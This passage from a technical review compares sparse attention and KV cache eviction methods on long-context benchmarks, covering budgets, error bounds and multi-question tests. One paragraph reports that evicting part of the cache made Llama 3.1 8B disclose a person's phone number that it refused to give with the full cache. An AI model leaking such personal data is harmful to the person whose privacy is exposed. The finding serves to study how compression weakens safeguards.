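On the three tasks with one question, all six methods lost very little accuracy even at a budget of 1/20. With several questions at once, scores fell substantially at budgets of 1/5 to 1/10. On the tasks with high scope or high dispersion, some methods already lost accuracy at 1/2 to 1/3. An operator who tests only single questions could therefore choose a budget several times too small for other uses, and an average over all nine tasks would hide the problem.

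In prefill, the best method depended on the task. Vertical-Slash did well at finding specific facts because it can pick single tokens. Block-Sparse did better on tasks such as variable tracking and Story Filtering, where different parts of the prompt need different entries.

FlexPrefill, which adapts its budget to each head, did no better than Vertical-Slash. However, the results at 16K tokens don't test adaptive budgets at the four smallest budgets, because Nawrot and colleagues had found that they worked poorly there and gave every head the same budget instead. *RBS-Attention* (2026) also found FlexPrefill behind, on RULER at 128K tokens with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that scores 89.7% with full attention. MInference scored 68.6% while computing 1.8% of the query-key pairs, and FlexPrefill scored 65.9% while computing 6.7%. Lai and colleagues had found FlexPrefill far ahead of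 MInference, but they ran MInference with its recommended settings, not with a matched budget.

In decoding, Quest had the best results overall and tolerated smaller budgets than any prefill method. It can choose different blocks for every token and never permanently discards an entry. Some of its lead comes from how the study counts the budget. At 16K tokens and a budget of 1/20, SnapKV kept 819 tokens per head and Quest read 816, but Quest also read block summaries 1/16 the size of the cache. In total, Quest read about 11% of the cache and SnapKV 5%.

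Larger models did not tolerate sparsity better on average, but in the Qwen family the effect of size went in opposite directions on easy and hard tasks. On Story Retrieval and the RULER needles, which all sizes solve almost perfectly with full attention, a budget of 1/20 lowered the 72B model's score by 0.20 and the 7B model's by 0.50. On variable tracking and Story Filtering, it lowered the 72B model's score by 0.21 and the 7B model's by only 0.03. The 7B model already did badly on these harder tasks, so it had less to lose, but the 72B model also lost a larger share of its score. Nawrot and colleagues conclude that sparsity does the most damage when a task is near the limit of what a model can do, and that tests with near-perfect scores can't show this.

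### Ada-SnapKV: different budgets for different heads

SnapKV keeps the same number of cache entries for every head, although heads spread their attention very differently. *Ada-KV* (Feng, Lv and colleagues, 2024) found that most heads of Llama 3.1 8B need only about 5% of the cache to cover nearly all of their attention, while a few need much more. An equal budget therefore keeps entries that most heads don't need and drops useful entries from the few that need more.

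Ada-SnapKV first scores the tokens as SnapKV does, with votes from the window and pooling. Then, in each layer:

1. It puts the scores of all heads into one list and picks the B highest, where B is the budget for the whole layer.
2. It counts how many of these come from each head, and that count becomes the head's budget.
3. It mixes the counts with an equal split, so that no head ends up with almost nothing.
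4. Each head keeps its own highest-scoring tokens up to its budget, plus the window.

Suppose a layer has two heads and four places to fill, and each head scores four tokens:

| Head | Scores | Kept with equal budgets | Kept with adaptive budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 2 tokens, 0.95 | 1 token, 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.30, 0.28, 0.22, 0.20 | 2 tokens, 0.58 | 3 tokens, 0.80 |
| Total | | 1.53 | 1.70 |

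Moving one place from head 1 to head 2 gives up 0.05 of the attention in one head and gains 0.22 in the other. Feng and colleagues prove that this matters for the error. If head i keeps a share a of its attention, and C is the largest size of any value after the layer's final projection, the error in the layer's output y is at most

$$\lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert_1 \le 2C \sum_{i=1}^{h} (1 - a_i)$$

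where h is the number of heads. In the example the bound falls from 0.94C to 0.60C. Taking the highest scores from a common list makes the total share kept as large as possible, so no other split of the budget gives a lower bound. A lower bound doesn't guarantee a lower error, but the actual error was also lower on most of the documents that Feng and colleagues tried. The proof assumes that the attention observed in the window is the attention the answer will need.

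It isn't clear how step 3 weights the equal split against the counts. The published formula, with its default of 0.2, takes 80% of each budget from the equal split and 20% from the counts. Nawrot and colleagues instead guaranteed each head 20% of an equal share. In their tests, guarantees from 10% to 50% worked about equally well, and results dropped sharply as the guarantee approached 100%, where the method becomes plain SnapKV.

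Adaptive budgets helped most with retrieving exact strings. Feng and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on 16K-token RULER prompts, deleting cache entries before the question arrived. When they kept 80% of the cache, SnapKV returned 62.4% of the UUIDs hidden in essays (S-3), while Ada-SnapKV, which uses adaptive budgets, returned 97.6%. When they kept 20%, adaptive budgets raised the average over all thirteen RULER tasks from 44.0 to 53.3. On LongBench, with the question visible and 1,024 entries kept per head, the gain was only 0.3 points.

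In Nawrot and colleagues' tests, Ada-SnapKV consistently beat SnapKV, with the largest gains on tasks with several questions, particularly Story Retrieval. The way Ada-SnapKV divides the budget among heads could explain this. A head that looks up 16 facts has to spread its attention over many places, so it receives a larger budget, while a head that attends mainly to the opening token receives a smaller one. The study didn't record which heads received larger budgets, so this explanation is an inference.

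### Stories and random strings

Quest beat Ada-SnapKV on Story Retrieval but lost to it on the RULER needles, although both tasks ask for several facts at known places. The answers in Story Retrieval are ordinary words, such as a city or an item, and each chapter differs from the next. In the needle task, all keys and values are random strings. Nawrot and colleagues suggest that random strings produce attention keys that are hard to tell apart. They also suggest that blocks of 16 tokens make this worse, because Quest scores a mixture of 16 such keys while Ada-SnapKV scores each token separately. They did not measure how similar the keys were.

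Quest may also lead on stories because the eviction methods vote with only the last 256 tokens of the prompt. The prompt ends with the 16 questions and then the instructions, and together they are longer than this window. The window therefore misses many or all of the questions, so an eviction method votes mostly with tokens from the instructions. The needle task's question and instructions don't fit either, so the window could miss the four keys as well. Since Ada-SnapKV still won that task, the window's length can't be the whole explanation.

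### Why other tests put Quest ahead on needles

Wei and Gulcehre found that Quest copied UUIDs from 4K-token prompts far better than SnapKV did. Behnam, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *RocketKV*, a paper from NVIDIA and Georgia Tech, also compared the two methods, and they found that the order depends on length. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a budget of 4,096 tokens and ran 50 prompts per task:

| Task | Quest, 16K | SnapKV, 16K | Quest, 64K | SnapKV, 64K |
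|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-3 (UUID in essays) | 96 | 12 | 20 | 14 |
| MK-2 (number, only needles) | 96 | 96 | 76 | 54 |
| MK-3 (UUID, only needles) | 98 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| MV (four numbers, one key) | 98 | 75.5 | 48 | 71 |
| MQ (four numbers, four keys) | 98 | 94 | 77.5 | 88 |
| Average of all 13 tasks | 88.7 | 70.7 | 59.7 | 60.7 |

At 16K tokens, Quest scores 18 points higher than SnapKV on average, and the UUID tasks account for much of the difference. At 64K, Quest no longer leads. SnapKV does better on the two tasks that ask for four numbers, and neither method can copy UUIDs.

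The table below compares the three set-ups.

| Setting | Wei and Gulcehre | Behnam and colleagues | Nawrot and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt length | 4K | 16K to 96K | 16K to 64K |
| Quest's block size | 64 | varies with length | 16 |
| SnapKV's window | 64 | 32 | 256 |
| SnapKV's pooling width | not given | 7 | 21 |
| Eviction method closest to Quest | SnapKV | SnapKV | Ada-SnapKV |
| Place of the question | after the text | after the text | before and after the text |

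The studies rank Quest differently partly because they compare it with different versions of SnapKV. Nawrot and colleagues found Quest behind Ada-SnapKV, which had adaptive budgets and wide pooling. The other two studies gave SnapKV equal budgets, and Behnam and colleagues pooled over only seven positions, which protects three tokens after a peak. Pooling over 21 protects up to ten, about half a UUID. Behnam and colleagues' own method, RocketKV, first deletes part of the cache much as SnapKV does, then selects from the rest at every step. With Llama 3.1 8B, its best pooling width was 63 positions at 16K and 32K tokens and 511 at 64K and 96K. Its first stage keeps far more tokens than SnapKV would at the same budget, so the best width for SnapKV alone may be smaller.

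The budgets per head also differed. Behnam and colleagues counted all the entries read by each group of four query heads that share keys and values. SnapKV chooses separately for each head, so it could keep only about 1,000 tokens per head out of the 4,096. Quest made one choice for the whole group and spent half the budget on summaries, which left about 2,000 tokens that all four heads could read. When Behnam and colleagues changed SnapKV to make one choice per group, it improved, especially at small budgets.

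Block size alone can't explain the difference, because Quest copied UUIDs better than SnapKV in Wei and Gulcehre's test even though blocks of 64 tokens made its choice harder. In the RocketKV test, however, Quest's blocks seem to have grown with the prompt. The paper gives Quest's extra storage as the budget divided by the prompt length, which means that each block holds the prompt length divided by the budget, or about 4 tokens at 16K and 16 at 64K. If so, Quest's fall on MK-3 from 98% to 0% combines the effects of longer prompts and coarser blocks. Coarser blocks would also explain an extreme result from a test with one hidden sentence, where SnapKV scored 99% and Quest 18% with a budget of 512. At the longest prompts, about 109,000 tokens, each of Quest's blocks would have held about 200 tokens.

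The effect of the prompt format is conjecture. Nawrot and colleagues put the question both before and after the text, so the model already knows the four keys when it reads the needles. It could then mark the matching entries in a way that makes them easier for either method to find. They also ask the model to explain its reasoning before it answers. If it writes the values in the explanation, it can copy them from its own output, which SnapKV never deletes. No study has tested either effect directly, or varied block size, pooling, length and prompt format one at a time on the same model, so we can't say how much each contributes.

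### Longer prompts and the constant token budget

Nawrot and colleagues measure the loss as a relative error, the share of the full-attention score that a method loses. Averaged over all methods, tasks and models, the same fraction of the entries did less harm in longer prompts:

| Prompt length | Relative error at a 1/20 budget | Budget for an error of about 0.20 | The same budget in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
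| 16K | 0.33 | 1/10 | 1,640 |
| 32K | 0.26 | 1/15 | 2,180 |
| 64K | 0.20 | 1/20 | 3,280 |

The number of tokens a model needs grows more slowly than the text. When the prompt became four times as long, the budget had to double. Many methods use a constant token budget, which becomes too small as the text gets longer. If a method reads 1,640 tokens at every length, its budget falls from 1/10 of the text at 16K to 1/20 at 32K and 1/40 at 64K. The error rises from 0.20 at 16K to 0.26 at 32K. At 64K it must be above 0.20, but the study didn't measure it because it tested no budget below 1/20.

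The pattern is weaker when only a small loss is acceptable. To keep the error below 0.10, a budget of 1/5 was enough for 16K and 32K prompts, but a 64K prompt needed slightly more, so the number of tokens in the budget had to grow at least as fast as the prompt.

Nawrot and colleagues suggest that the cause is Herdan's law, which says that new words appear more and more slowly as a text gets longer. That could hold for stories, but in a text of random strings every needle is new. Scores also fall with full attention, which may contribute, because sparsity can do little further harm on a task the model already fails.

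Two tests from November 2026 extend the range. *CISA* (2026) adds sparse attention to finished models and doubles the budget each time the prompt doubles, from about 16,000 tokens at 128K to 66,000 at 512K, then keeps it at 66,000 up to a million tokens. One of its models, Inkling-Small, scored 2.9 points below full attention on RULER at 128K, 3.0 below at 256K, 1.9 above at 512K and 4.7 above at a million. Halving the fraction of the prompt read at the last step therefore did not lower the score relative to full attention, but fraction and length changed together, and full attention may have become less accurate at that length. Kobayashi and colleagues changed only the budget. On Qwen3.5-4B at 512K tokens, a budget of 1/16 gave an average close to full attention, while 1/32, about 16,000 tokens per query, lowered accuracy further on tasks with many competing needles.

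### What the savings amount to

Nawrot and colleagues calculated costs from formulas and did not time the methods. For prefill they count arithmetic operations, and for decoding the amount of data the processor reads from memory. Their estimates for Qwen 2.5, averaged over its four sizes, show what a budget of 1/5 saves:

| Phase | Share of the cost at 16K | Speedup at 16K | Share of the cost at 128K | Speedup at 128K |
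|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 40% | 1.5 | 80% | 2.8 |
| Decoding, 1 request | 7% | 1.06 | 35% | 1.4 |
| Decoding, 64 requests | 80% | 2.8 | 97% | up to 4.7 |

The share is the fraction of work spent on attention in prefill, and the fraction of memory reads that go to the KV cache in decoding. The speedups for one request are calculated from these shares.

The prefill speedups are slightly too high because the 40% includes computing the queries, keys and values, which a sparse method still has to do. If we count only comparing queries with keys and averaging the values, the published formula gives about 29% of prefill work at 16K tokens and 76% at 128K. A budget of 1/5 would then speed up prefill by about 1.3 times at 16K and 2.6 times at 128K. The formula also compares every query with the whole prompt, although a token reads only what comes before it. Software that skips the later tokens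 does half of that work, so a sparse method would speed it up even less.

The decoding speedups don't count the reading of Quest's summaries. Including them, a budget of 1/5 with blocks of 16 means reading about 26% of the cache, and the speedups for 64 requests fall to about 2.4 at 16K and 3.5 at 128K. For a single user, Quest can't save much at either length.

### A larger sparse model or a smaller dense one

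An operator with a fixed amount of hardware can run a small model with full attention or a larger one with sparse attention. Nawrot and colleagues compared these choices by plotting each model's average score on the nine tasks against its cost when serving 64 requests at once. They looked for the Pareto frontier, the set of configurations that no other configuration beats on both cost and score.

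For Qwen at 128K tokens, only highly sparse configurations were on the frontier. In prefill with Vertical-Slash, budgets from 1/5 to 1/15 were worthwhile, but a budget of 1/20 lost too much accuracy. In decoding with Quest, even a budget of 1/20 was better than switching to a smaller model with its full cache.

This works because the 72B model has ten times as many weights as the 7B model but a cache only 5.7 times as large. With 64 requests of 128K tokens each, most of the memory read is cache, so the 72B model can read about an eighth of its cache and match the total memory the 7B model reads with its full cache. Quest's summaries take up half of that eighth, which leaves about 1/16 of the cache for the tokens it selects.

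With Gemma 3 at 64K tokens, the result held for decoding but not for prefill. Most of Gemma's layers read only a short window, so attention makes up a smaller part of its prefill work. A large Gemma model with sparse attention therefore still needed more compute for prefill than a smaller dense one.

The finding depends on the mix of tasks. The average covers three single-question tasks, where scores hardly drop at any budget, and two tasks that require exact facts. Qwen 7B with full attention scored almost perfectly on the RULER needles, so a 72B model that loses 0.20 at a budget of 1/20 would be worse for looking up identifiers, even if both used the same resources.

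Nawrot and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, not reasoning models, which write long chains of thought and may need different cache entries as they go. They left out summarisation because they considered its automatic scores unreliable, so the study doesn't check SnapKV's large losses on GovReport. They also never made prefill and decoding sparse at the same time. For long prompts with short answers, prefill takes most of the computation, so a modest cut there can save more computation than a drastic cut in decoding.

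All six methods try to keep the entries that receive the most attention. Nobody has measured how close this selection comes to the one that would give the best answers, so we don't know how much a different selection rule could improve answers beyond what a better estimate of attention would.

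## Choices that go out of date: later questions and long outputs

In most of the tests so far, the model answered one question and stopped. In practice, a user may ask several questions about the same document, and a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. Later queries can need entries that the method skipped or deleted earlier.

### Two codes and two questions

Suppose a long prompt contains "The red code is 4821" and "The blue code is 7350", and the first question asks for the red code. That question, at the end of the prompt, gives the red code high votes and the blue code almost none, so SnapKV keeps the red one and deletes the blue one. Then the user asks for the blue code. One head might distribute its attention like this:

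| Query | Red code | Blue code | Other kept entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Second question, full cache | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Second question, after eviction | 0.50 | deleted | 0.50 |

The red code's share rises tenfold, so the model will probably answer 4821 or make up a number. A larger model would do no better, because nothing else in the text determines the digits. The model can recover the blue code only if another head kept it or a surviving neighbour carries part of it.

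Quest also skips the blue code while answering the first question, but keeps the code's entries in memory. Quest may still rank the wrong block first for the second question, but the answer remains available to read, as in the passkey experiment.

SnapKV can also recover by reading the whole prompt again for each question, which requires a full prefill every time. *KVzip* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared this with reusing the cache that SnapKV had cut down for the first question, using Llama 3.1 8B on SQuAD passages with several questions each. SnapKV was accurate when it started afresh for every question, but its accuracy fell sharply when it reused the cache, as expected from the SnapKV paper's evidence that different instructions select different entries.

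### What a one-time choice assumes

In *A Probabilistic Interpretation of KV Cache Eviction*, Geh, Israel and colleagues (2026) treat attention weights as probabilities, so an attention head's output is the expected value of an entry drawn with those probabilities. After eviction, the head computes the same expectation over only the kept entries.

This gives a simple expression for the error. Suppose a later query n would give a share ε of its attention to deleted entries. Let μ be the weighted average of the values in each group. The full output z and the output after eviction differ by

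$$z_n - \tilde{z}_n = \varepsilon_n\,(\mu_{\text{deleted}} - \mu_{\text{kept}})$$

A one-time choice is therefore safe if later queries give the deleted entries little attention, or if the deleted values have about the same average as the kept ones. For the blue code, ε is 0.9 and the values differ, so neither condition holds. SnapKV can check ε only for the queries it has already seen. *Rethinking KV Cache Eviction via a Unified Information-Theoretic Objective* (2026) describes such attention scores as an estimate of which keys are queried often. The estimate is useful only if future queries resemble past ones, and a new question may be different. *ForesightKV* (2026) makes a similar point about reasoning models, where one eviction must work for whole blocks of future queries.

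Choosing entries well is hard even when the query is known. Geh and colleagues prove that deciding whether some subset of a given size keeps the error within a limit is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. In their proof all the keys are equal, so the output is a plain average. Finding half of the entries with exactly the same average as the full set is then a version of the partition problem, the problem of splitting a list of numbers into two halves with equal sums. This is a worst-case result, and we can infer little from it about typical prompts.

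Geh and colleagues also propose choosing at random instead of keeping the top scores. Their method draws m entries, with replacement, from a distribution π based on a selector's scores. It keeps every entry drawn at least once and multiplies its later, unnormalised attention weight by

$$w_i = \frac{c_i}{m\,\pi_i}$$

where c is the number of times the method drew entry i. This makes up for the missing entries on average, and the error shrinks as m grows. Suppose the scores from the first question give one token of the blue code a probability of 0.001, and m is 500. The token survives with a probability of 39%, where a top-scores rule would certainly delete it. But if the code has four tokens and their draws are roughly independent, all four survive only about 2% of the time. No reweighting can bring back a value that the method has deleted.

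In tests on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B, the random method matched or beat existing eviction methods at low and middle compression, and its ranking varied less from task to task. StreamingLLM, by contrast, came first on question answering with the Llama model and last on needle tasks with several keys. The tests were small, with 130 RULER examples and LongBench documents under 3,000 tokens, and each text had one question.

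Another approach is to guess the future queries. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) has the model write several short continuations and uses their queries to score the prompt's tokens before deleting any. With a budget of 128 entries, this raised Mistral-7B's average on RULER at 16K tokens from 45.2 to 51.1, but scores on some tasks fell. The gains shrank with larger budgets. The method probably can't help with the blue code, because continuations of a prompt that asks for the red code will mostly be about the red code.

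### SCBench: several questions about one text

*SCBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark in which several questions share one text. It has 931 sessions across 12 tasks, with about five questions per session and texts averaging 227,000 tokens. In multi-turn mode, the questions follow one another in a conversation. In multi-request mode, separate requests share the stored cache of the text, so a method has to process the text without seeing the question.

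Three of the tasks test retrieval of exact strings. In one, the model must find the value of a given key among 2,500 pairs of random 36-character strings. In another, it must find the string with a given beginning and ending in a list of 6,000, where some strings match only one of the two. In the third, it must find all variables that lead to a given number through a chain of assignments.

The table shows average scores for Llama 3.1 8B. RetrievalAttention keeps the full cache in ordinary computer memory and searches it for the best keys at each step. MInference saves work only in prefill and generates with full attention. All the sparse methods had a budget of 1/32, or about 4,096 tokens.

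| Method | Exact strings, multi-turn | Exact strings, multi-request | All tasks, multi-turn | All tasks, multi-request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 57.1 | 29.5 | 48.7 | 37.2 |
| MInference | 39.1 | 28.9 | 42.5 | 36.4 |
| RetrievalAttention | 25.0 | 17.9 | 29.4 | 25.8 |
| Quest | 8.2 | 6.7 | 22.1 | 19.6 |
| SnapKV | 6.1 | 0.3 | 20.9 | 15.2 |
| StreamingLLM | 0.4 | 0.0 | 15.5 | 14.5 |

Li, Jiang and colleagues conclude that a cache smaller than the text is almost unworkable for conversations with several turns. But the exact-string scores are weak evidence that SnapKV's choices go out of date. On the key-value task, SnapKV scored 0 on the first question, while the full cache scored 62, so SnapKV's score could not fall on later questions. The budget was too small, which fits SnapKV's losses on UUIDs at much larger budgets. Quest kept every entry but did little better on exact strings,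 so keeping the entries isn't enough if the selector can't find them.

The effect of later questions is clearer in the summaries. SnapKV scored 36.2 on the first summary, 82% of the full cache's 44.2. Over the next four turns, SnapKV averaged 29.3 and the full cache 39.5, so the share fell to 74%. Hiding the question had a larger effect on tasks such as finding a function in a code base or answering questions about a novel. On those tasks, SnapKV's average fell from 19.0 with the question visible to 9.7 without it, while MInference's fell from 40.4 to 35.6.

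The test also raises the multi-turn scores by placing the correct answers to earlier questions in the conversation, rather than the model's own, so each new question comes with worked examples. When the model saw its own answers, the full-cache score on the fifth question dropped by 21 points.

### Eviction that needs no question

KVzip scores entries without any question by having the model repeat the text. It works in four steps:

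1. The model reads the text as usual and fills the cache.
2. KVzip cuts the text into chunks of about 2,000 tokens. For each chunk, it gives the model an instruction to repeat the text, followed by the chunk itself, so the model doesn't have to generate anything.
3. Each entry's score is the highest attention weight it receives from any token in this second reading.
4. KVzip keeps the highest-scoring entries across all heads, up to the budget, and deletes the rest.

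The idea is that if the model can reproduce the whole text from a cache, it should also be able to answer any question about the text from that cache. Kim and colleagues found that the entries the model needed to repeat a passage included most of those it needed to answer questions about it or summarise it. However, the model needed quite different entries for two different questions. In the red and blue example, the model must copy both codes when it repeats the text, so both get high scores.

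KVzip's second reading takes about twice as much computation as the prefill, so the total is about three prefills, however many questions follow. If SnapKV runs a fresh prefill for each question, it takes more computation than KVzip from the fourth question on.

Kim and colleagues tested KVzip on 12 datasets, including nine SCBench tasks, and every method had to compress the text before seeing a question. With Qwen2.5-7B and 30% of the cache, KVzip was nearly as accurate as the full cache on the retrieval tasks, except for finding strings by their beginning and ending. SnapKV and the other eviction methods tested lost accuracy on retrieval even with 90% of the cache. These scores aren't comparable with those in the SCBench table, because 30% is about ten times the budget used there.

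Eviction also changed whether a model refused a request. Kim and colleagues put a person's phone number in the text and asked Llama 3.1 8B for it. The model refused with its full cache but gave the number with 40% of the cache. KVzip keeps what the model needs to reproduce the text, which may not include what leads it to refuse.

Two methods published in October 2026 reduce the computation needed for the second reading. *EchoPress* (Lin, Geng and Bourgeat, 2026) estimates most of the scores from queries and keys already computed during prefill, and has the model repeat only the first chunk to calibrate the estimates. With Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, it matched KVzip's accuracy when deleting 50% to 90% of the cache, and reduced the added computation by a factor of 1.7 to 19.6. *KV²* (Wesch, Liu and Niehues, 2026) picks likely tokens with a score that takes little compute, and has the model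 reread only those. On RULER at 16K tokens, with 2% of the cache kept (about 330 tokens), Qwen3-8B scored over 40 points higher with KV² than with the next best method.

### An index that falls behind the output

Some full-cache methods find keys with an index. They group the prompt's keys into clusters of similar vectors, represent each cluster by its centre, and at each step search only the clusters closest to the query. *ParisKV* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that such an index goes out of date during long outputs, because the model keeps adding keys that the centres, computed from the prompt, don't represent well. In competition mathematics, the prompt may be a few hundred tokens long and the solution tens of thousands, so the model adds most of the keys after the method has built its index.

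ParisKV uses centres that don't depend on the text:

1. It scales keys and queries to length 1 and applies the same random rotation to all of them, which spreads their content evenly over the dimensions.
2. It cuts each vector into pieces of eight dimensions and assigns each piece of a key to the nearest of 256 fixed directions.
3. For each query, a key earns points for every piece whose direction is close to the query's. The highest-scoring keys, typically 5% to 10%, become candidates.
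4. It estimates the candidates' true scores from compressed copies of their keys and reads the 100 best entries in full, along with the most recent tokens.

The fixed directions are spread evenly over all possibilities, so any new key is close to one of them. Quest should also avoid this particular problem, because it updates a block's minimum and maximum with every new token.

Qi and colleagues tested the method on the 2025 AIME, a 30-problem mathematics competition, and allowed up to 38,900 output tokens. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts. PQCache and MagicPIG are earlier methods that search the cache.

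| Model | Full cache | ParisKV | PQCache | MagicPIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 86.7 | 80.0 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.3 | 73.3 | 16.7 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 50.0 | 53.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |

MagicPIG normally reads all generated tokens. Qi and colleagues modified it to select among them too, because it would otherwise save almost nothing on short prompts, so its low scores are for the modified version. In a separate test of ParisKV's design, scaling, rotation and fixed centres raised the share of the true top 100 keys it found from 36.5% to 64.3%. The remaining misses may matter less for reasoning, where the model can often restate or recompute a result, than for copying a password.

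On RULER at 128K tokens, where outputs are short, the differences were much smaller. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 84.1 with its full cache, 83.5 with ParisKV and 79.3 with Quest. On MK-2, where it had to pick one number from a text full of similar ones, the scores were 89.6, 82.0 and 64.6, in the same order. The published table leaves out both UUID tasks.

### Errors that build up in the cache

Long outputs also suffer from errors in the stored entries themselves. When a model generates a token with partial attention, each layer's output is slightly wrong, and the next layer computes the token's key and value from it. Later tokens read these entries from the cache and pass the error on. *TidalDecode*, a 2024 paper on sparse decoding, calls such tokens "polluted". It proposed recomputing them periodically, but its experiments didn't include this step.

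*Rectified Sparse Attention* (Sun, Ye and colleagues, 2025) implements this repair in a method called ReSA. The method selects blocks with Quest's minimum and maximum summaries, and query heads that share keys also share a selection. After every 32 generated tokens, the model processes those 32 again in parallel with full attention, then replaces their cache entries and updates the block summaries. The 32 tokens share one pass over the cache, so the refresh adds an average of 1/32 of the cache to what Quest reads per step. With blocks of 16 tokens and a budget of 1/10, the total is 0.19 of the full cache per step.

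Sun and colleagues measured accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems, using two small reasoning models whose solutions averaged 6,000 to 8,000 tokens:

| Model | Full attention | Sparse, no refresh | ReSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-Distill 1.5B | 46.8 | 43.5 | 45.6 |
| R1-Qwen-Distill 7B | 60.7 | 57.7 | 60.5 |

The refresh recovered nearly all of the loss in the larger model and about two thirds in the smaller one. On the 2024 AIME, the smaller model recovered only 1.7 of the 6.1 points it had lost. Without a refresh, reading the first two layers in full, as Quest does, didn't help the 7B model, which scored 57.4. With 4-bit weights and 256K tokens of context, ReSA made generation up to 2.42 times faster.

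In another experiment, Sun and colleagues had a model use sparse attention to predict the last 32 tokens of book excerpts. Predictions were best when full attention had produced all the earlier cache entries. Refreshing the cache every 32 tokens came close, and never refreshing it was worse. Much of the damage in long texts therefore came from the stored entries rather than the current step's selection. *Sparse Attention with Entropy-Triggered KV Refresh* (2026) similarly found that inherited errors caused most of the loss at steps where the model is least certain of its next token, so its method refreshes the cache only at those steps. The method ran faster than both full attention and refreshing at fixed intervals, and its outputs were shorter than with fixed intervals. Accumulated errors can make a reasoning model write more, which uses up part of the time that sparse attention saves.

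*Retrospective Sparse Attention for Efficient Long-Context Generation* (2025) avoids a full pass. When a later step loads entries that an earlier token missed, the method uses them to revise that token's output and overwrites its stored keys and values.

These repairs do little to help the model copy a string from the prompt. Quest and ReSA read the prompt with full attention, so its cache entries are exact. The model miscopies a digit when the selector misses the block containing it at that step. A refresh up to 32 tokens later corrects the stored entries, but the wrong digit stays in the text.

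## Changes that recover lost answers

A model can miscopy a digit because it reads too few cache entries, reads the wrong ones, or never learned to work with only part of its cache. Researchers have tried changes aimed at each cause, and the results help show how much harm each one does.

### Too few entries, or the wrong ones

In the RocketKV paper, Behnam and colleagues compare practical selectors with an ideal one called Exact-TopK, which reads the entries with the highest true attention scores at every step and ignores the compute needed for scoring. The comparison shows how much a model loses from a small budget when the selection follows the true attention.

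The table shows RULER scores for Llama 3.1 8B with a budget of 256 tokens, which is 1/64 of a 16K prompt and 1/256 of a 64K prompt. In S-3, the model must retrieve a UUID hidden in essays, and in MK-3 it must retrieve one UUID among many.

| Method | S-3, 16K | MK-3, 16K | Average of 13 tasks, 16K | MK-3, 64K | Average, 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 100 | 100 | 91.3 | 100 | 84.9 |
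| Exact top-k | 100 | 98 | 90.4 | 58 | 79.6 |
| SnapKV | 0 | 0 | 26.3 | 0 | 23.0 |
| Quest | 0 | 0 | 5.3 | 0 | 2.1 |
| RocketKV | 100 | 100 | 86.3 | 94 | 81.2 |

At 16K tokens, the ideal selector lost less than one point on average, so nearly all of the loss with Quest and SnapKV came from reading the wrong entries. The budget is tight for both methods. It leaves SnapKV 64 tokens per head, 32 of them in its window, and Quest 128 after its summaries. But SnapKV lost most of the UUIDs in S-3 even with 4,096 tokens.

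Reading few tokens also lowers accuracy on longer prompts. On 96K-token prompts, the full cache scored 88% on MK-3, while exact top-k scored 14% when reading 256 tokens and 58% when reading 1,024.

RocketKV, however, did much better than exact top-k on MK-3 at 64K, and at 96K it scored 52% with the same budget. Each score comes from only 50 prompts, but gaps of 36 and 38 points are too large to be chance. Reading the entries with the most attention therefore does not always give the best answer.

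### RocketKV: a coarse deletion, then a fine choice

RocketKV started from a measurement of one attention head in Mistral-7B. Behnam and colleagues recorded the 256 cache entries that the head scored highest at each step while the model answered 200 questions about research papers. The prompts ran to 25,000 tokens, but no more than about 1,200 different entries appeared in the top 256 over a whole answer. A method that kept those 1,200 could therefore safely delete most of the cache, and choosing 256 from what was left would be easier. Other heads may need more, since the measurement covered only one head and one set of questions.

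RocketKV works in two stages:

1. When the prompt ends, it runs SnapKV's vote and deletes the tokens with the fewest votes. Query heads that share keys and values keep the same tokens. It pools votes over 63 positions, which protects up to 31 tokens after a peak, enough for a whole UUID.
2. For each generated token, it scores the surviving entries in small blocks, using Quest's minimum and maximum. To save reading, it uses only the dimensions in which the query's values are largest. It then runs ordinary attention over the entries in the best blocks.

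If c is the prompt length divided by the budget, the first stage shrinks the cache by a factor of c^r and the second by the rest, where

$$r = \min(0.2 + 0.06\log_2 c,\; 0.8)$$

For a 16K prompt and a budget of 256, c is 64 and r is 0.56. The first stage shrinks the cache 10.3-fold, to about 1,600 tokens. The second stage groups these tokens into blocks of three and scores each block on about half of its dimensions. Reading the block summaries takes half of the budget, which leaves about 128 entries per step for attention.

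Neither stage does nearly as well alone. With 256 tokens at 64K, SnapKV averaged 23.0, the second stage without deletion averaged 22.8, and the two together averaged 81.2. Deletion probably helps by leaving fewer blocks to rank, which allows finer summaries, and by removing many of the competing needles, since the vote already depends on the question. Removing those needles could explain how RocketKV beat exact top-k, which has to rank the right entries against every decoy in the prompt.

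Like SnapKV, RocketKV does poorly on later questions, so Behnam and colleagues also tested a version that keeps the whole cache in memory instead of deleting entries. It repeats the first stage for each new question, and the second stage chooses only from the entries the first stage selected. On SCBench's exact-string tasks, with several questions in one conversation and a budget of 4,096 tokens, the full cache scored 49.5, the version without deletion scored 44.8 and ordinary RocketKV scored 18.9. The two versions of RocketKV use the same selection rule and budget, so the 26-point gap between them comes from deleting entries that later questions needed.

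The original RocketKV made decoding up to 3.7 times faster on an A100 with one request and cut peak memory by up to a third. The version for conversations saves no memory.

### UNIQUE: an average plus an offset

RocketKV makes the ranking easier by shrinking the set of candidates. UNIQUE, from Microsoft, changes the block score instead. MoBA's average can hide one strong key among weak ones, and Quest's extremes overrate blocks whose keys are merely spread out. Deng and colleagues use the average and add an offset for the spread:

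$$s_j(q) = q \cdot \bar{k}_j + \lambda\, \lVert q \rVert\, \sigma_j, \qquad \sigma_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i \in \text{block } j} \lVert k_i - \bar{k}_j \rVert^2}$$

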